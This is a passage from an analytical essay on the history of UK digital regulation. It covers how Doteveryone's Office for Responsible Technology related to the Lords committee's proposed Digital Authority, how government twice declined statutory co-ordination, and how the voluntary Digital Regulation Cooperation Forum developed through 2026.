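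Ofcom had been cautious about taking appeals. Bakhurst explained that under the "BBC First" system, viewers must normally complain to the BBC before they can go to Ofcom. The BBC received about 250,000 complaints a year, and Ofcom looked at fewer than 200 in its first year of regulating the corporation. That low share is encouraging for plans like Doteveryone's, in which companies handle complaints first. But Bakhurst said that the number of online complaints would be much larger, that an appeals process could be extremely labour-intensive for some of the big companies, and that the best solution was not clear-cut. The committee still recommended giving Ofcom the power to hear appeals, without estimating how many it would receive.

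Having Ofcom handle complaints avoided the conflict of interest in Doteveryone's plan and separated settling disputes from advising regulators, as Open Rights Group had suggested. It did not resolve the group's free speech objection, because Ofcom is also a public body.

### Where did the idea come from?

In paragraph 236, two paragraphs before recommending the Digital Authority, the committee described the Office's three purposes in one sentence and cited the October 2018 report. The peers therefore knew about Doteveryone's plan when they finished their own. In the introduction, they also named Doteveryone among several groups whose work reinforced their view that action was necessary. They did not say they had based the Digital Authority on the Office, and transcripts of their hearings show that they were discussing a co-ordinating body before Doteveryone published the plan.

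Denham appeared before the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications on 11 September 2018, a month before the launch of the Office. According to the transcript, Lord Gilbert began by saying that the peers were particularly interested in horizon scanning. Lord Gordon of Strathblane said that various witnesses had complained in writing about the confusing number of regulators. He asked whether a co-ordinating body could keep them to the same principles, or whether the country needed "a meta-regulator standing above all of them".

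Denham replied that she liked the idea of a co-ordinating body, which could look ahead, identify future gaps in the law and help regulators get the resources they needed. She thought the new government centre on data, apparently the CDEI, might be suitable. Later she added that an expert body could watch for changes in public concern. When Lord Gilbert said she did not seem to be formally advocating such a body, she said only that it "could" work. The committee wrote in its report that Denham "suggested establishing" a body to scan the horizon and help co-ordinate regulators. That overstates her part, since the peers raised the idea and she agreed with it.

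Ofcom's witnesses appeared on 9 October, the day before Doteveryone launched the Office. Baroness Quin asked them whether an overall co-ordinator was needed. The transcript from the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications records that Yih-Choung Teh, Ofcom's group director for strategy and research, saw "real attractions" in an overarching body and said that Ofcom could benefit from help with its digital capabilities. He then said there was "some echo of that" in Doteveryone's proposals on regulating for responsible technology. The committee quoted the phrase "real attractions" in its report but left out his reference to Doteveryone.

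Teh's remark is the best evidence in the hearings that Doteveryone's work had become part of the discussion. It is unclear whether he meant the October report, which Ofcom may have seen before publication, or the green paper, in which Ohrvik-Stott and Miller had also given their proposed regulator an advisory role. Either way, he was comparing Doteveryone's work with an idea Baroness Quin had just put to him.

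The committee also cited Damian Tambini, a media policy academic at the London School of Economics, who thought governments had regulated in a fragmented way. He wanted a response co-ordinated across several policy areas, partly because powerful international companies might otherwise play policymakers off against each other. As the committee reported it, he argued for co-ordination without calling for any particular institution. The Royal Academy of Engineering also called for a strategic approach, warning that the response might otherwise be piecemeal.

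Denham's answers alone covered several of the Digital Authority's functions: finding gaps, anticipating future developments and following public attitudes. Raising public awareness also had a source in the committee's earlier inquiry on children and the internet. Lord Gilbert told Ofcom that this inquiry had found plenty of good work on online literacy but a significant lack of co-ordination. The pool of expert investigators is perhaps the closest match to a specific Doteveryone proposal, though Teh had asked for something similar in general terms.

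The power of instruction, the most distinctive part of the committee's design, is closer to Lord Gordon's meta-regulator than to anything in Doteveryone's October plan. Doteveryone, Denham and Teh all thought the CDEI might take on some of the work, but the committee recommended a new body.

Doteveryone most likely helped to develop an idea that the peers were already considering. Denham and Teh were answering questions in a hearing, while Doteveryone had published a detailed plan, and a committee can recommend a new institution more easily if someone has already worked out what it might do. The peers could still have reached much the same recommendation without the plan. Select committees discuss their draft reports in private, so the public record does not show who proposed each function.

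Doteveryone's *2018/19 Annual Review* (2019), its main account of the period, did not mention the Digital Authority. It did credit Doteveryone's work on regulation with having "influenced policy in the UK and Europe" and listed the ICO and Ofcom among those who had endorsed that work. Dido Harding, who had recently stepped down as a Doteveryone trustee, supported the recommendation in the House of Lords' *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report) Debate* (2019) without attributing it to the think tank. Doteveryone kept promoting its own plan after the committee had reported. In its July 2019 response to the government's proposals on online harms, Doteveryone (2019) still pointed to its Office for Responsible Technology as the way to make regulation coherent.

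## How did the government respond, and what was built instead?

The government agreed that digital regulation needed co-ordination but never created the Digital Authority. In 2020 three regulators set up a voluntary body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It has since taken on several of the functions proposed for the authority, but it cannot instruct its members.

### The response of May 2019

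The House of Lords Select Committee on Communications published the government's response on 15 May 2019. Ministers considered the committee's recommendations "closely aligned" with their own approach, according to *Government responds to House of Lords Communications Committee's report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. They relied heavily on work already under way, including the Online Harms White Paper, which DCMS and the Home Office had published in April as part of the Digital Charter. It proposed a statutory duty of care towards users and an independent regulator to enforce it. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, ministers also cited the CDEI and two expert reviews, Jason Furman's on competition in digital markets and Frances Cairncross's on the future of journalism.

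When the Lords debated the report on 12 June, Baroness McIntosh of Hudnall read out the government's passages on the Digital Authority (Hansard, 2019). Ministers accepted the need for "a coordinated and coherent approach" across the regulators. They planned to use the government's "convening power" to bring companies, civil society and regulators together to find solutions where possible. They also thought that merging functions, or restructuring regulation more broadly, could help. They thanked the committee and promised to "carefully consider" its recommendation, which McIntosh called "a bit lukewarm". Ministers said that it was for Parliament to decide on the proposed joint committee of both Houses.

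*Regulating UK Digital Services* (2019), by the law firm Reed Smith, said the government would establish "a central regulatory body" to co-ordinate internet regulation and enforce the duty of care. This appears to confuse the Digital Authority with the online harms regulator, since the passages McIntosh read out contain no commitment to a co-ordinating body. On the committee's smaller proposals, the paper reports that the government rejected annual statements of the data that companies hold, because it considered privacy notices sufficient, and did not go as far as the committee on a public interest test for mergers between companies with large stores of data.

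### The argument in the Lords

Lord Gilbert opened the debate by asking for "co-ordination, not proliferation, of regulators". Several reviews had each recommended a new regulator, and he feared that carrying out their proposals separately would fragment the system further. He also thought that spotting problems early would make regulation more proportionate, because companies could help solve them while still designing a service.

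Baroness Harding, the former Doteveryone trustee, drew on her experience of running companies to argue that government should bring its digital specialists together. Established businesses had learned to do this, at least for a time, because the skills were scarce and the issues overlapped. She said the technology industry already lobbied as one, while the government dealt with online safety and competition separately. DCMS also had conflicting roles, since it had to attract investment from the companies it was trying to restrain.

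Her business analogy supports a central team of experts better than a permanent authority. She said that companies did not need to keep their specialists together "for ever", whereas the committee had proposed no end date for the authority. Also, a chief executive can order departments to co-operate, but regulators have separate legal duties and are supposed to be independent.

Baroness Kidron, a committee member and campaigner for children's rights online, gave an example of the lobbying. The ICO had drafted a code requiring online services to protect children's data. According to Kidron, the Internet Association, which represented Facebook, Google and others, wanted to limit the code to services aimed at children and to treat anyone over 13 as an adult. She and Harding feared that ministers would give way. However, the code that the ICO introduced in September 2020 covered users up to 18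 on any service that children were likely to use. The episode shows that the lobbying was real, but that an existing regulator under DCMS could withstand it.

Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, said that the idea of yet another regulator "sets alarm bells ringing". He thought DCMS could both promote the technology industry and oversee its regulation, and pointed out that the Digital Authority would need a parent department too. It would, but the committee had chosen the Cabinet Office, which was not responsible for promoting the industry. McNally was open to reform and wanted a joint committee of both Houses to examine a draft bill. He also liked the idea of making such a committee permanent.

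Lord Maxton, for Labour, doubted that one country could regulate the internet. He warned that companies might leave and innovation might suffer. McNally answered that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law he had helped to negotiate as a minister, showed that countries could agree common rules. Maxton's objection applies more to the duty of care than to the Digital Authority, which would have supervised British regulators rather than foreign companies.

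Lord Gordon of Strathblane, another committee member, wanted the authority to be able to tell the health service what to do, "or even the Treasury". This went beyond the committee's published design, which recommended a power to instruct regulators, not government departments. His speech probably did little to reassure peers who were already worried about creating another powerful institution.

### Would the Digital Authority have been a new regulator?

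Lord Ashton of Hyde, the DCMS minister, agreed that regulators needed a coherent approach but wanted the government to provide the oversight. His main objection was speed, because some online harms needed immediate action and he worried about setting up "a completely new regulator" while co-ordinating the existing ones. When Lord Stevenson of Balmacara appeared unconvinced that the government was considering the idea, Ashton replied that "we are considering it, and we will consider it further".

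"Regulator" describes the authority poorly, because none of its ten functions involved making rules for companies, licensing them or fining them. The committee had also treated a possible new internet regulator as a separate question, for later. The closest thing to a new regulator in the government's plans was its own proposed enforcer of the duty of care, a job the committee had wanted to give to Ofcom, at least at first.

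Ashton's concern about speed is more persuasive. Ofcom, the ICO and the CMA get their powers and duties from statute, so a body able to instruct them would almost certainly have needed an Act of Parliament. But the government's preferred measures also needed legislation. It introduced the Online Safety Bill in March 2022, and the bill became law in October 2023, more than four years after the White Paper. Ministers could also have started horizon scanning, public surveys and a shared pool of experts without a new law.

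Ashton said the CDEI would do part of the forward-looking work. Stevenson asked how it could give independent advice from inside DCMS. Ashton replied that the government intended to put the CDEI on a statutory footing when it found parliamentary time. The government never did so, and in 2024 it renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and kept it inside a department.

Ministers also said the Digital Charter's six principles were close to the committee's ten. Stevenson listed those missing from the Charter: accountability, transparency, and the committee's final principle of democratic accountability, proportionality and evidence. These were among the principles most relevant to how regulators should behave.

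### The regulators' own forum

Doteveryone, which had developed the plan in most detail, called for the Office for Responsible Technology again in May 2020. It closed the same year, so it could not argue for the plan when the committee returned to the subject.

The government gave online safety to Ofcom and put a new Digital Markets Unit inside the CMA. This avoided the proliferation of regulators that Lord Gilbert had feared, but made it more important for the larger regulators to work together, because their new responsibilities overlapped.

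The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the DRCF in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, became a full member in April 2021 after a period as an observer. The forum's purpose is to make the members' regulation more coherent, pool their knowledge and skills, anticipate new technology, promote innovation and work with regulators abroad. In 2021 its members employed everyone who worked for it.

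The DRCF's 2021 evidence to the committee, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum—written evidence (DRG0019)*, gives an example of regulators co-operating. Data protection and competition policy can conflict, because a company that stops sharing users' data with its rivals may protect privacy but also strengthen its own position. In May 2021 the CMA and the ICO published a joint statement on how the two policies fit together. They then applied it in the CMA's investigation of Privacy Sandbox, Google's plan to replace the cookies that advertisers use to track people in its Chrome browser. Nobody instructed the regulators to do this, though both were willing to co-operate.

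The DRCF said it could deliver some of the benefits of a Digital Authority without a new body. It said a new body would need more co-ordination, might duplicate scarce resources, and could make it less clear who was responsible for what. Harding had argued that the shortage of skills was a reason to bring experts together in one institution, but the regulators drew the opposite conclusion. Their view is plausible if a new body would have to recruit from them, though they also had an interest in avoiding an authority that could give them orders.

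In April 2021 the three founding regulators acknowledged the "potential limitations of a voluntary approach" and suggested legal duties to consult and co-operate, according to the House of Lords Library.

### The committee tries again

The committee, renamed the Communications and Digital Committee, opened a follow-up inquiry in July 2021. Rachel Coldicutt gave evidence again on 16 November (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). By then she ran the research organisation Careful Industries and was a non-executive director of Ofcom, though she was not speaking for the regulator.

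Lord Lipsey told Coldicutt he had received an unsolicited email advertising a financial product and could not decide whether to complain to the FCA or to the Information Commissioner. She thought the DRCF was "a very useful administrative body", but that it would not help a member of the public in his position. She said people still needed "a front door for redress", and providing one had been among the Office's main purposes. She recognised that nobody loved the idea of more and more regulatory bodies, and suggested the more modest step of building a public service on top of the DRCF, with different skills and more regulators involved.

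The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its conclusions in *Digital regulation* on 13 December 2021. It called the DRCF "a small step in the right direction" and cited Coldicutt among the witnesses who saw it as progress, but did not recommend her proposed front door.

Other witnesses were concerned about who was missing from the forum. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics who had advised the 2019 inquiry, noted that the DRCF was working on children's rights without giving the Children's Commissioner a seat. At an earlier session, Kate Davies of Ofcom had told the committee that expanding the forum too quickly could make it harder to get things done. Both points are reasonable, because four regulators can agree on a plan more easily than fourteen but may overlook problems that mainly concern the other ten.

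The forum also had no procedure for settling disagreements. The committee gave the example of encryption, which one regulator might encourage to protect privacy and another might try to limit to protect children. Stephen Almond of the ICO confirmed that the forum could not overrule a member. Another witness, Elena Abrusci, thought that the stronger regulators might dominate without an independent chair.

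The committee recommended turning the DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board. The board would have an independent chair accountable to Parliament, other independent members, and the power to resolve conflicts by directing the regulators. More statutory regulators would join as full members, and bodies without statutory powers could take part in work on their own subjects. All the board's regulators would have duties to consult and co-operate. The committee also repeated its call for a joint committee of both Houses to examine how regulators used their powers and whether they needed new ones.

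This plan was narrower than the Digital Authority. The committee wanted to strengthen an existing forum rather than create a new body. It described the power to direct members as a way of resolving conflicts, whereas the authority could have instructed a regulator to deal with a neglected problem. The committee also admitted that a shortage of skilled staff might make its original proposal hard to achieve, at least in the short term. Will Hayter, who worked on digital markets at the CMA, had warned that each regulator could have ten people studying the same new technology, which would not be a responsible use of scarce resources.

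### The government's second refusal

The government replied on 28 March 2022. It agreed that horizon scanning and co-ordination needed to improve but rejected the statutory board. The House of Lords Library quotes the government's main reason, that such a body would "inappropriately delegate power to manage trade-offs between regulators". The government thought it should make those choices itself, working with Parliament.

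This is a better argument than Ashton's concern about speed. Deciding how much privacy to give up for children's safety is a political choice, and voters cannot remove an appointed chair who gets it wrong. But ministers and Parliament cannot settle every conflict in advance, so regulators have to interpret broad laws. Without a formal procedure, regulators will probably negotiate the trade-offs among themselves, and it will be harder for the public to see who decided what.

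Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay defended the decision in a Lords debate in July 2022 (Hansard, *Digital Regulation*, 2022). He said a statutory body would be slower than the DRCF and would confuse accountability while regulators' remits were still changing. He said the government would instead add specific legal duties where the new laws overlapped. Ofcom would be able to share more information with other regulators, and the Digital Markets Unit would have to consult Ofcom, the ICO and the financial regulators. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 later put the duty to consult into law. Parkinson also said the DRCF had held round tables with outside bodies, including the Advertising Standards Authority and the Electoral Commission.

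In November 2021 Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, said a joint committee would be the best way to oversee Ofcom's online safety powers, and her colleague Chris Philp thought the idea might be useful more widely. In its March 2022 reply the government nevertheless rejected a joint committee for all digital regulation, because it might duplicate existing committees' work. The joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill supported the proposal, but the Commons DCMS committee thought existing select committees could do the job. There is no sign that the two Houses have since set up the joint committee.

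### The position in 2025 and 2026

The DRCF still exists, and its legal status has not changed. The FCA still describes it as a voluntary forum with four members. Rijo's explainer for the trade publication PPC Land, *DRCF* (2026), notes that it has no power to break a deadlock between them. On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission took over the functions of one member, the ICO, as announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body kept the ICO's powers.

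The forum's priorities have moved closer to the government's interest in economic growth. In the 2025/26 workplan, the DRCF's chair chose as the year's theme making the UK an attractive place to innovate. The sixth workplan, which the DRCF (2026) published in April, continues the work on horizon scanning and skills, and adds research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a Research Lab to co-ordinate the members' studies.

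The forum's main recent test is personal AI agents, software that can browse, send messages and buy things on a person's behalf. If an agent buys an unsuitable financial product using someone's private data, the problem could concern the FCA, the Information Commission and the CMA at once. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November the forum's members set out their expectations of companies in a letter to four ministers, which the DRCF (2026) published. This is the kind of early, joint work that the committee wanted from the Digital Authority, but it does not show what would happen if the regulators disagreed.

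The government itself has found that the wider problem persists. In its 2025 plan for regulation across the economy, *Action Plan regulators and regulation support growth*, it said that separately developed laws had created "increasing uncertainty as to regulators' roles and remits", and that its own imprecise guidance had often made this worse. That weakens Ashton's and Parkinson's case for leaving co-ordination to ministers, although the plan was not specifically about digital regulation.

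The table compares the committee's 2019 design with the arrangements in late 2026.

| Part of the Digital Authority's design | Does it exist? |
|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Yes, through the DRCF |
| Engagement with the technology sector | Yes, through the DRCF and its members |
| International liaison | Yes, it is one of the DRCF's objectives |
| Raising public awareness | Partly: it is in the DRCF's 2024 vision, but there is no single public service |
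| Finding gaps and recommending new powers | Partly: regulators and advisers can report gaps, but no statutory body reviews the whole system |
| Helping regulators apply the law consistently | Partly: the DRCF issues joint statements, but the government did not adopt the ten principles |
| Informing Parliament and government | Partly: the DRCF publishes its work and writes to ministers, but has no duty to report to Parliament |
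| Expert investigators for all regulators | Partly: the four members develop skills together, but there is no sign of a pool open to every regulator |
| Surveying public attitudes | Partly: the DRCF and its members research particular subjects |
| Protecting human rights and children's rights | Partly: regulators do this under separate laws |
| Power to instruct regulators | No |
| Independent chair and board members | No |
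| Quarterly reports to Parliament and a joint committee | No |

The DRCF does more for its four members than for anyone else. Targeted advertising, Doteveryone's original example of a gap, still involves one regulator inside the forum, the Information Commission, and one outside it, the Advertising Standards Authority. The two can discuss the subject at a round table, but if each leaves it to the other, the DRCF cannot make either act.
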